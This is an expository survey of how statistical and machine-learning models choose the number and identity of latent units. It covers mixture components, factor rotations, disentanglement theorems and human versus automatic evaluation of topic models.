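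The effect appeared at ordinary sample sizes in their simulations, where they fitted mixtures of bell curves to between 50 and 10,000 points. When the true groups were bell-shaped, the posterior settled on the correct number, one or two. When the groups followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when 99% of the data came from two bell-shaped groups and only 1% from a Laplace distribution.

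Cai and colleagues saw the same pattern in gene activity from 3,008 mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the posterior captured the known number of cell types, but it moved to higher numbers as they added cells. A match with human categories at one sample size is therefore weak evidence that a model has discovered those categories, unless the match survives when the sample grows. Cai and colleagues allow that estimates from a limited sample may still be useful if the analyst accounts for their dependence on sample size.

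### Growth classes in a population without groups

Psychologists debated a version of this problem in 2003. Growth mixture models group people by how a measurement changes over time, and might separate children whose aggression declines from those whose aggression stays high. Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran simulated non-normal data from a population with no subgroups, and found that models with several classes could still appear best. The relationships estimated within those classes were also unreliable, so researchers could miss real predictors and find spurious ones.

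*Psychological Methods* published comments by David Rindskopf, by Bengt Muthén, and by Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly, along with a reply from Bauer and Curran. Muthén discussed newer statistical tests and argued for checking classes against outside evidence, for example whether poor progress in mathematics predicts dropping out of school. Cudeck and Henly objected to the search for a true number of classes, since every model is false and a false model can still summarise data and make predictions. Their argument is a good defence of using the classes as a summary, but it gives less support to the claim that two kinds of children exist.

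Later simulations largely support the warning. *A Monte Carlo evaluation of growth mixture modeling* covers 1,955 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. The usual fit measures often selected the wrong number of groups, and frequently selected several when the data came from a single group with a skewed distribution. When there were two to four groups, the measures often selected too few unless the groups differed strongly. So the upward drift applies to large samples, and an analyst with a small sample may well miss real groups.

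In a related type of model, everyone in a class follows the same trajectory apart from noise. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe how these classes can approximate a smooth distribution of trajectories, as a histogram's bars approximate a smooth curve. In one of their simulations, trajectories varied continuously, with no true groups. The number of classes with the best BIC was 4 with 250 people, 6 with 500 and 7 with 1,000, because more data justified a finer approximation. A psychologist could probably give each class a sensible name, such as "high and declining", but the boundaries between classes would move with a larger sample.

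### Deciding how much misfit to ignore

One remedy is to require the model to explain the data only approximately. Suppose a fair coin appears to land heads 51% of the time because of recording errors. With enough tosses, a standard analysis will reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Miller and Dunson instead calculate how probable each hypothesis is given only that the recorded data are close to what the model would have produced. With a tolerance of about two percentage points, their method still favours a fair coin at 51% heads but rejects it at 56%.

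They call the result a coarsened posterior. When they measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, there is a simple approximation. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power below 1:

$$p_\alpha(K,\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;p(K,\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid K,\theta)^{\zeta_n},\qquad \zeta_n=\frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}$$

θ stands for the weights and shapes of the components, and α sets the tolerance, with smaller values allowing more misfit. The model then behaves as if it had nζ_n observations instead of n. With α = 100, this effective sample size is 50 when n is 100 and 99 when n is 10,000, and it never exceeds 100. Estimation error therefore stops shrinking, and K stops rising. As a rough guide, using the effective sample size in the made-up case with α = 1,000 gives K = 3 at N = 1,000 and K = 4 at N = 100,000, after which K does not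 increase.

Miller and Dunson fitted mixtures of bell curves to samples of 20 to 10,000 points from two skewed groups. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior added more and more components, which hid the two large groups. The coarsened posterior with α = 100 strongly supported two components, however large the sample. It matched the exact shape of the data less well and lost some predictive accuracy, but a person looking at the graph would recognise the two groups it described.

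The analyst still has to choose α, which sets how much misfit to ignore. Like Anderson's coupling parameter and β in the work on colour words, it controls how fine the groups are. Miller and Dunson suggest basing α on the expected size of the errors or comparing results over a range of values, and they say a way to infer it from the data would be useful. The choice hardly mattered in a time-series example where each value depended on the previous four, since any α between 100 and 1,200 mostly gave the correct number. But for the speeds of 4,215 galaxies, values of 100 to 500 gave roughly the three or four groups visible in a histogram, and larger values broke these up. An astronomer interested in finer structure might reasonably prefer a larger α.

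As another remedy, some analysts keep the surplus components and merge those that seem to describe one group. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) instead weights the observations unequally, which in large samples approximately maximises a coarsened likelihood.

Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, argue that a researcher who wants to discover real processes should accept a model that predicts less well. Their method checks each component separately. For every candidate K, they measure the discrepancy D_k between the data that the model attributes to component k and the shape it assumes for that component. They then add up only the discrepancies above a tolerance ρ:

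$$R_\rho(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\;D_k-\rho)$$

The analyst takes the smallest K with the lowest total. Once a component fits to within ρ, splitting it further doesn't lower the total. Li and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the true number of groups in large samples if ρ equals the actual misfit of the worst-fitting true group and models with fewer groups fit clearly worse. The second condition matters because a ρ large enough to allow for the skew of one group could also allow the procedure to merge two different groups.

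In simulations with two or three variables, the method chose the wrong number of groups in 18% of datasets, compared with at least 40% for three common rules of thumb. On 80 sets of mouse cells of known types, its median error was two groups too many with one measure of discrepancy and one group too few with another. So the answer can depend on the analyst's choice of measure as well as on the tolerance.

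Li and colleagues set ρ either by looking for a K that stays best over a wide range of small tolerances, or by using similar datasets that people have already labelled. They tried the second approach on blood cell measurements that experts had sorted by hand. The same tolerance worked best for all six calibration datasets, whereas the best α for the coarsened posterior varied widely between them. On six new datasets, both methods averaged 0.91 accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, but the new method took 2 hours and the coarsened posterior took 30. The elbow method, a rule of thumb from the 1950s that stops adding clusters once they no longer reduce the spread within clusters by much, scored 0.95, though most of its lead came from a single dataset. The two more elaborate methods used the experts' own categories to set how much misfit to ignore, and therefore how many groups to report.

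## Can different units fit the data equally well?

Even the right number of units does not settle what the units are. Suppose people take a verbal test and a mathematics test, and two uncorrelated factors lie behind their scores. Each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor and 0 on the other. A psychologist can rotate these factors by 45 degrees, which replaces them with two new ones, A and B, that mix the old ones equally:

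| Test | Verbal factor | Mathematics factor | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0.8 | −0.57 | 0.57 |

The covariance of the two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. It is zero for the original factors, and also for A and B, because −0.57 × 0.57 and 0.57 × 0.57 cancel. Both pairs of factors explain 0.64 of each test's variance. The original factors describe two separate abilities, while B describes a general ability and A describes a contrast between people who are better with words and people who are better with numbers. Some disagreements about the structure of personality are partly about rotations like this one.

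The same thing happens at any angle and with any number of factors. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give the algebra. For any rotation matrix P, the factor model satisfies

$$x=\Lambda\xi+\delta=(\Lambda P)(P^{\top}\xi)+\delta$$

If the factors ξ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the rotated factors P^⊤ξ have the same distribution, so the original and rotated models give every dataset the same probability. Held-out data cannot distinguish them, and neither can AIC or BIC, because both models have the same number of parameters. Unlike the errors in counting groups, this problem remains even when the model is exactly right and the sample is unlimited.

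Statisticians say that a model is not identifiable if different units can fit the data equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) defines a model as identifiable if two parameter values that generate the same distribution of data must be equal. In practice, analysts also call a model identifiable if the possible units differ only in their order, sign or scale.

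### An impossibility theorem for flexible models

In the late 2010s, many researchers trained variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They hoped each number, or unit, would describe one factor, such as an object's colour or position. They called a representation disentangled if changing one factor changed only one unit.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that data alone cannot guarantee that a model recovers the factors that generated the data. For any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new units that have the same joint distribution, even though every new unit depends on every original factor.

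The proof uses the rotation again. Suppose that an object's size and brightness are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The proof converts each factor to a standard bell curve by matching percentiles, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28. It then rotates the two bell curves by 45 degrees, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and converts the results back to the range from 0 to 1. An object with size 0.5 and brightness 0.5 keeps those values, but if its size alone rises to 0.9, both new units rise to 0.82. Like size and brightness, the new units are independent and evenly distributed. A sufficiently flexible decoder can reverse the transformation and produce exactly the same images.

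Despite the theorem, autoencoders might find disentangled units in practice because of their inductive biases, the built-in preferences of a model or training method for some solutions over others. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. They used six methods, six settings for each method, and 50 random seeds, and gave every model ten latent units. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

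The team also checked whether reconstruction error, or three other measures that need no labels, could identify the better models. They found some correlations with disentanglement but no clear pattern, and judged that selecting models this way was unlikely to work. Borrowing settings from a different, labelled dataset helped only a little. These settings did at least as well as random ones in 59% of trials when the disentanglement measure stayed the same and 55% when it changed.

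An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion with more than 14,000 models and eight datasets. It also illustrates how uncertain the scores are. Two models that looked about equally disentangled scored 0.66 and 0.33 on one measure but 0.77 and 0.94 on another, reversing their order.

These experiments are now dated. They covered one family of autoencoders on simple images, and much of the later theory concerns which further assumptions would make the units identifiable, as several kinds do.

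### Sources that are not bell curves

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent sources. If at most one source follows a bell curve, the mixtures determine the sources except for their order and scale. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the conversion to bell curves and back used in its proof is not linear.

Suppose most people in the opening example score zero on both factors, and a few score very high or very low on one of them. On a scatter plot, the points form a cross. If the psychologist rotates the axes by 45 degrees, anyone with an extreme score on one new factor also has an extreme score on the other. The new factors are uncorrelated but not independent, so only the original axes satisfy the independence assumption. If the original factors instead follow independent bell curves with equal variance, the points form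 a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that no other distribution of independent variables has this property.

Psychologists used a similar idea long before ICA. In the 1930s and 1940s, Louis Thurstone recommended the rotation that leaves as many entries as possible at zero, and met what he called "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is the most popular automatic version. It chooses the rotation that makes the squared entries in each column vary as much as possible, so that most are either close to zero or large.

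Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, explain when this finds the true factors. They first compute the principal components, the K dimensions that capture the most variation. With enough data, these are the true factors after an unknown rotation. Varimax then looks for the rotation with the largest sum of average fourth powers, assuming that each factor has mean 0 and variance 1. For two factors, the sums are as follows:

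| Distribution of each factor | Average fourth power | Sum for the true factors | Sum after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for 90% of people, otherwise one high or one low value | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Bell curve | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| All values in a range equally likely | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Varimax recovers the true factors in the first case, cannot distinguish between rotations in the second, and gives the wrong one in the third. In general, it requires that the factors be independent and that their average fourth power exceed 3, meaning their tails are heavier than a bell curve's. Rohe and Zeng prove that any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time meets the second requirement. By looking for zeros, Thurstone was therefore also indirectly checking that the data could determine the rotation.

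They applied the method to 300,000 *New York Times* articles and kept eight components. In plots of one component against another, the articles lay along streaks at various angles. The varimax rotation lined these streaks up with the axes without changing the quality of the approximation. Sparsity therefore selected these eight units from the many sets that fit equally well.

Independence is a demanding requirement, since abilities are often correlated with each other, and so are topics. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) also asks whether varimax still works when the factors are only slightly heavy-tailed or when their number grows with the data.

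### Anchor words

Topic models have a different solution, which relies on anchor words. An anchor word has a reasonable probability in one topic and almost none in the others. *Learning Topic Models* (2012) gives the example of "soccer" for a sports topic. The word need not appear in most sports articles, but an article that contains it is almost certainly partly about sport. A model in which every topic has an anchor word is called separable.

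Anchor words determine the topics through their co-occurrence with other words. Each word has a profile of how often it occurs with every other word. An anchor word's profile reflects only one topic, while any other word's profile is a weighted average of the anchors' profiles. The anchors' profiles are therefore the corners of a shape that contains all the others. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which finds the corners first and then expresses the other words in terms of them. It also mentions weaker conditions under which the topics can still be recovered.

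The equivalent condition for factor models is that each factor has at least two tests that depend on it alone. Adding a second verbal test and a second mathematics test to the opening example would meet this condition. The condition would then rule out factors A and B, because every test loads on both. But if the mind really had a general ability and a contrast, assuming this condition would produce the wrong factors, and they would fit the data just as well.

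Separability also does not determine how broad a topic should be. The word "soccer" could anchor a topic about all sports or one about soccer alone, and both models could be separable.

### Sparse codes with many combinations

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which the data determine a sparse dictionary's features, even when there are more features than data dimensions. Each data point must equal Wz, where W is the dictionary and z is a code with at most k non-zero entries, and no two different codes this sparse may produce the same data point. If the data also contain enough examples of every combination of k active features, any other dictionary that reconstructs them perfectly with equally sparse codes has the same features, up to order and scale.

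Each feature can be isolated because it appears in different combinations. When two features are active at a time, the data points that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that use features 1 and 3 lie in another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If two features always occur together, there is no second plane to determine such a line, so reconstruction cannot separate them.

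One version of the theorem assumes k + 1 random examples of each combination of k active features. With 100 features and 3 active at once, that is about 650,000 data points. With 16,384 features and 32 active, there are more than 10^99 combinations, so no dataset could contain them all. This many examples is sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that a number of samples proportional to n log n is enough for n-dimensional data if the dictionary has no more features than the data have dimensions and the activity is random.

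A neural network's activations are unlikely to meet such conditions exactly. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) therefore makes no assumption about how the data arose and asks which features can survive at an optimum of the training objective. Features can easily survive if the others can still take their full range of values when one is off. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", can also survive if their directions are at right angles. Two features are unstable if their directions are similar and they are never both inactive. The features a dictionary finds therefore depend partly on which ones its objective can keep separate.

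### Information beyond the data points

For flexible nonlinear models, a more general solution is to use information about where each observation came from. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) pairs each observation with an auxiliary variable, such as its position in time or, for a brain scan, what the person was looking at. It trains a network to distinguish real pairs from pairs with a shuffled auxiliary variable. With unlimited data, the network recovers the original sources, each up to its own transformation.

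The sources must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and the variable must change their distributions in sufficiently varied ways. For ten sources, the variable needs at least 21 different values. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that this theorem doesn't show how much data is enough. Pairs of observations can also supply the missing information. According to *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), Locatello and others later proved that the units are identifiable when the observations in each pair share some of their factors.

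Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) do without such information in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They assume that factors change the data in perpendicular directions, so that a small change in one never resembles a small change in another. Under some further technical conditions, this makes the factors identifiable even if they are correlated, provided that every combination of their values can occur. They present the result as a challenge to the belief that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It is consistent with the earlier theorem, which allowed arbitrary models, because their assumptions exclude most of the rival models in advance.

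In their example, an observer can describe a ball's position on a field by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle from the centre. On a rectangular field, every combination of the two side distances can occur, so their rule selects that description. On a circular field, the same reasoning would seem to select distance and angle. A player might find either description natural, whatever the field's shape.

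### Unique units and recognisable units

A proof that the units are unique holds only under its assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that such results establish which distinctions an analyst can recover from the available data and assumptions, "not a unique ontology of concepts".

People may not recognise a unit that is unique in this sense. A news agency's standard closing paragraph could produce a sparse, independent source with its own anchor words. The source would return in every large sample, but few readers would call it a topic. People can also recognise units that are not unique. A psychologist can name "verbal ability" and "mathematical ability" as easily as "general ability" and "better with words than numbers", although both pairs fit the test scores equally well. A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that no other unit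 would fit the data equally well.

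## Do topic models that predict better have topics people understand?

In the 2000s, researchers who proposed a new topic model usually tested how well it predicted unseen documents, or how much it helped with another task such as document retrieval. They often printed a few topics to show that they made sense, but rarely measured whether people agreed. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) reported the first experiment to measure this, and found that models that predicted better often had topics that made less sense to people. Many researchers then stopped judging topic models by predictive fit, although the experiment is better evidence about choosing between types of model than about choosing the number of topics, K.

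### Three models and their predictions

The three models in the experiment differ in what they assume about the mix of topics in a document. LDA treats the proportions of different topics as nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together often, as elections and legislation might. An older model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), assumes nothing about the mix and fits separate proportions for each training document.

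Chang and colleagues fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns because early trials required too much encyclopaedic knowledge from participants. They set aside 20% of the documents for testing. The table gives the average log-probability per word in these documents, where values closer to zero are better.

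| Collection | K | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

CTM had the best score in three of the six rows. It came first in five on a second measure, how highly each model ranked the words that actually appeared in a document. Some margins were tiny. With 150 topics on the *New York Times* articles, CTM's and LDA's perplexities differed by only about 0.1%.

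Every model predicted better with more topics, so an analyst choosing K by this score would have picked 150 each time. However, the researchers estimated each test document's topic proportions from the same words they then scored. A model with more topics has more ways to match those words, so the score may favour a large K more than a stricter test would.

### Finding the intruder

For the word intrusion task, Chang and colleagues took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic but high probability in another. Most people shown "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" will pick "apple". If a topic's words have little in common, people have to guess. The topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

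$$\mathrm{MP}_k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_{k,s}=\omega_k)$$

Here S is the number of people, i_{k,s} is the word that person s picks for topic k, and ω_k is the true intruder. Random guessing would give about 0.17. One LDA topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed that word in the topic.

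The topic intrusion task tests whether the model assigns topics to documents sensibly. People saw a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the document's most probable topics, and the fourth was a random topic with a low probability. The score for document d, the topic log odds, compares the weight the model gave the true intruder, θ_{d,∗}, with the weight of the topic that each person picked, θ_{d,s}:

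$$\mathrm{TLO}_d=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log\theta_{d,*}-\log\theta_{d,s}\right)$$

The best possible score is 0. Suppose the true intruder has a weight of 0.001, and two of eight people instead pick a topic with a weight of 0.1. Each mistake contributes log 0.01, or −4.6, so the average over the eight people is −1.15. In the experiment, a Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored badly.

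Chang and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Eight people did each job, which had ten tasks and paid 7 to 15 cents.

### Model type and number of topics

LDA usually had the highest model precision. CTM did worst on both human tasks, although it usually predicted best. The researchers suggest that word intrusion may have been unfair to CTM. If a model has closely related topics, such as elections and legislation, the intruder in one may come from the other, and people could miss it even if both topics are coherent.

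This explains CTM's results on topic intrusion less well, since the intruder there is a topic to which the model gives a low probability in the document. But topic log odds also depend on how small the model's smallest weights are. If the true intruder in the example above had a weight of 0.0001, the same two mistakes would give a score of −1.73 instead of −1.15. LDA's prior and the smoothing that the researchers applied to pLSI both keep weights away from zero, which may have raised those two models' scores relative to CTM's.

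The results for the number of topics, K, are weaker. Within each type of model, precision tended to fall as adding topics improved the predictions, and Chang and colleagues concluded that finer topics may be less useful to people. The decline was clearest for pLSI, which they thought might be overfitting. Topic log odds hardly changed with K for LDA and pLSI, and got worse only for CTM. Each trend is based on three values of K per collection.

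Related topics may also make intruders harder to spot as K grows. With 150 topics, a model may have separate topics for baseball and basketball, so the intruder among baseball words can be a basketball word. Prouteau and colleagues measured how similar each intruder was to the topic's own words and found that people did worse with more similar intruders, though the correlation was weak (−0.145). Adjusting for similarity did not change their ranking of the six methods.

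In the 2009 experiment, going from 50 to 150 topics improved predictions without making the topics easier to understand. This does not show that the number of topics with the best predictive fit is a bad choice, because fit was still improving at 150 and the experiment did not test fewer than 50. Word intrusion would also miss an arbitrary split of the sports articles, because the top words of both topics could still all be about sport.

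Later evidence on K is also limited. Prouteau and colleagues found that accuracy on word intrusion fell from 100% to 82% when BERTopic, which clusters document embeddings, had 54 topics instead of 10. LDA did better with 54 topics than with 10. They judged that they would need far more annotations to establish a trend. *An Image is Worth K Topics* (2025) reports a similar test with pictures. People found the intruder much more often than chance at several values of K, including 10, which the researchers chose as too few, and 150, which they chose as too many. People can apparently make sense of individual topics over a wide range of K, so such tests may not help much in choosing K.

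### Automatic coherence

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The most popular, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. For words w_i and w_j, it is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

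P(w_i) is the probability that a short window of text, often ten words long, contains w_i, and P(w_i, w_j) is the probability that it contains both words. These probabilities come from a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. Suppose two words each appear in 1% of windows. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.01% of windows. If they instead appear together in 0.1%, their NPMI is log 10 divided by log 1,000, or 0.33. NPMI is 1 if the words always appear together and 0 if they are independent. A topic's coherence is the sum or average of NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

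The denominator corrects a bias towards rare words. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) gives the example of two topics that people rated as equally coherent, one about music albums and one about hormones. Without the denominator, the music topic scored 0.37 and the hormone topic 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because words like "album" and "song" are common. With it, they scored 0.56 and 0.59.

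Lau and colleagues reused the topics from the 2009 experiment and asked people to rate their coherence on a three-point scale. When they averaged the scores over all the topics in each model, the correlation between NPMI and the ratings was 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for the news articles. The correlations for individual topics were lower, at 0.64 and 0.74, but slightly higher than the correlation between one person's ratings and everyone else's.

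The high correlations come from only nine models per collection, which differed in both type and K. They show that NPMI could distinguish between those models, but not that it can find the best K for any one type of model.

Lau and colleagues also found that a topic can do well on word intrusion but get a low coherence rating, or the reverse. People gave a very low rating to a topic containing "choice", "count", "give", "i.e." and "simply", yet everyone found the intruder, "unionist", because it was the most distinctive word on the list. A good business topic did badly on word intrusion because it included the word "loch", which people took for the intruder.

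Coherence scores can also move in the opposite direction from human accuracy as K changes. Prouteau and colleagues found that C_V, another popular score, was higher with about 50 topics than with 10 for all six methods, but for most of the methods, people did better at word intrusion with 10. An analyst who chose K by C_V would therefore have picked the larger models, much as one who used predictive fit would have in the 2009 study.

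### When the scores find a winner and people do not

By 2021, most new topic models were neural networks, and their designers relied on NPMI to show that the models were better than LDA. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed forty papers that claimed a neural model produced more coherent topics, and found that none included a systematic human evaluation.

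The team then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the 50-topic version with the highest NPMI. At least 15 people judged each topic in each of two tasks, word intrusion and a three-point coherence rating. The team used more people than the 2009 experiment's eight because they calculated that eight were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

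D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, with LDA second. The models were much closer in people's judgements, with D-VAE doing better on word intrusion and LDA on ratings. Average word intrusion accuracy was between 0.7 and 0.8 for every model, and average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

The team repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as rival models to see how often this mismatch would mislead a researcher. Of the significant differences in NPMI between such sets, 31% to 48% had no matching difference in people's judgements, depending on the task and the collections of text. C_V did better, but its rate was still at least 19%.

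This is partly because D-VAE's topics used specialised vocabulary. People said they were familiar with the words in its topics about 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the other two models. One of its Wikipedia topics, about warships, included "conning", "turrets" and "amidships". Such words occur together in a narrow set of articles, which gives them a high NPMI. D-VAE's human scores rose when the team left out answers from people who didn't know the words, but the differences between models were still larger in NPMI than in human scores.

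Some topics scored badly because the judges lacked the background to recognise them. An LDA topic from the *New York Times* included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and only 23% of people found the intruder. The words come from the newspaper's property listings, so a regular reader might have recognised the topic at once. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that evaluations should consider who will use the topics and for what purpose.

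Language models have not clearly solved automatic topic scoring. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), a GPT model gave the same high coherence rating to topics about students, freedom, women and Russia, although readers differed in how they interpreted them. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) examines topics whose words change over time and reports that the correlation between traditional coherence scores and human judgement ranged from strongly positive to negative. A language-model score helped in several cases, but how well it worked depended on the type of topic model.

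### Judging topics by using them

Coherence scores evaluate only a topic's words, not the documents a model assigns to it. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ranked models with 50 topics by NPMI, a coherence score, and by how well their topic proportions helped to classify documents, and the two rankings disagreed. Tests based on actual use can cover both the words and the documents.

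In *ProxAnn* (2025), Hoyle and colleagues asked people to name a topic, judge whether further documents fitted it, and rank those documents by how well they represented it. The study compared LDA, BERTopic and a neural model that uses sentence embeddings, on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills. Each model had about 50 topics, and the researchers tested eight of these per collection. After they removed careless answers, they had responses from at least three people per topic.

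The researchers measured agreement between people with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For judgements of fit on Wikipedia, alpha averaged 0.71 for LDA's topics, 0.57 for BERTopic's and 0.55 for the neural model's. On the bills, it was between 0.31 and 0.37 for all three models. As a check, the researchers also made six groups of Wikipedia articles from existing human labels, and alpha for these was 0.80. People can therefore do the task consistently when a group matches a recognised concept.

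LDA's weights also matched people's judgements best on Wikipedia, while the weights for several BERTopic topics correlated negatively with those judgements. The exact ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only eight topics per model and results varied a lot between topics. People disagreed most about topics that were too broad or combined several themes, which is what merging topics would produce. LDA also sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because it had no better one. More topics might help with both problems, though the study did not vary the number of topics.

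The researchers also gave the tasks to language models. On single documents, the better ones agreed with people about as well as another person would. They were less reliable at ranking whole topics. Almost all their correlations with the human ranking were below 0.5, although one person's correlation with the others was often no higher.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) tested whether topics helped people learn about a collection. They recruited 120 people, 15 for each combination of four tools and two collections. The collections were congressional bills and 2,000 science fiction summaries that a language model had written around 16 themes. Participants answered questions about the collection from their own knowledge, then answered them again using a tool. A typical question was what US governments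 do to manage land use, so a good answer had to draw on many documents.

The tools were LDA with 65 topics, two systems in which a language model writes the topics (TopicGPT and LLooM), and BASS, the team's own system. In BASS, a language model suggests labels for selected documents, and the user accepts, changes or rejects them. A classifier then applies the user's labels to the remaining documents.

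Answers became closer to the reference answers whichever tool people used, and on the bills the size of the improvement did not differ significantly between tools. Three annotators also compared pairs of answers without knowing which tool each person had used, and they agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.73 for the bills and 0.76 for the stories. They most often preferred answers from people who had used BASS. On the bills, they also preferred answers from users of TopicGPT and LLooM to those from users of LDA.

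TopicGPT lost this advantage on the stories, where it merged most of the 16 themes and produced only one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. On the bills it produced 73 topics, so letting a language model decide the number of topics did not reliably give a useful level of detail. These systems used GPT-4-generation models, and newer models may do better.

On the bills, LDA had a higher purity than BASS (0.70 against 0.54) but a lower adjusted Rand index (0.27 against 0.45). One would expect this if LDA split the official categories more often. The researchers chose 65 topics for LDA to roughly match the number that the language-model systems produced on average.

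BASS users started with no topics and created as many as they wanted, an average of 46 for the bills and 53 for the stories. They accepted 93% of the suggested labels for the bills but only 62% for the stories. Li and colleagues report that users liked having control over the topics but found it hard to know when to stop adding them.

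## What happens to topics when prediction sets their number?

Researchers can test whether predictive fit selects the right number of topics by creating a collection whose topics they already know. Andrea Lancichinetti and colleagues did this in *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (2014). In their simplest test, each topic was a language, no two languages shared a word, and each document was a random sample of words from one language. LDA still usually predicted held-out documents best with more topics than languages.

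The same happened with 23,838 abstracts from six journals in fields such as geology and economics. Choosing K by held-out likelihood gave 20 to 30 topics. This is less clearly a mistake, since any journal covers several subjects, but different runs also produced quite different topics, with a similarity of only 55% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is identical. With K set to six, LDA split the larger journals and combined the smaller ones.

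### Why large topics split and small ones merge

Suppose most documents are in English, a few are in French or Spanish, and the model has three topics. It can give each language a topic, or split English into two "dialects" and merge French with Spanish. Merging doubles the vocabulary of the shared topic, so each French or Spanish word becomes half as probable. This lowers the log-likelihood by log 2 per word, or 6.9 for a ten-word document.

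Splitting English into two dialects raises the log-likelihood slightly, because documents differ by chance. If English has 20 equally common words, about 60% of ten-word documents lack any given word. One dialect can leave that word out while the other uses it more often. This raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.48 per English document. Lancichinetti and colleagues calculate that the model that splits English fits better than the correct one once English makes up about 94% of the collection. Held-out data would not reveal the mistake, because new documents vary by chance in the same way. Longer documents would reveal it, unless English made up an even larger share of the collection.

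Large topics usually have real subtopics, so splitting them improves the fit even more. In another example, half the documents are in English, and these are about either music or science. Each subject uses 950 words, 900 of them shared. If one topic covers both subjects, only the words that belong to a single subject become less probable, and these make up about 5% of the English text. But there is so much English text that separating music from science improves the fit more than separating two languages that together make up less than 2.6% of the documents. A model with one topic too few will therefore merge the two languages.

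An analyst who wants the small topics has to keep raising K, and by the time they appear, the large ones have split. The resulting topics tend to be of similar size even when the true ones are not.

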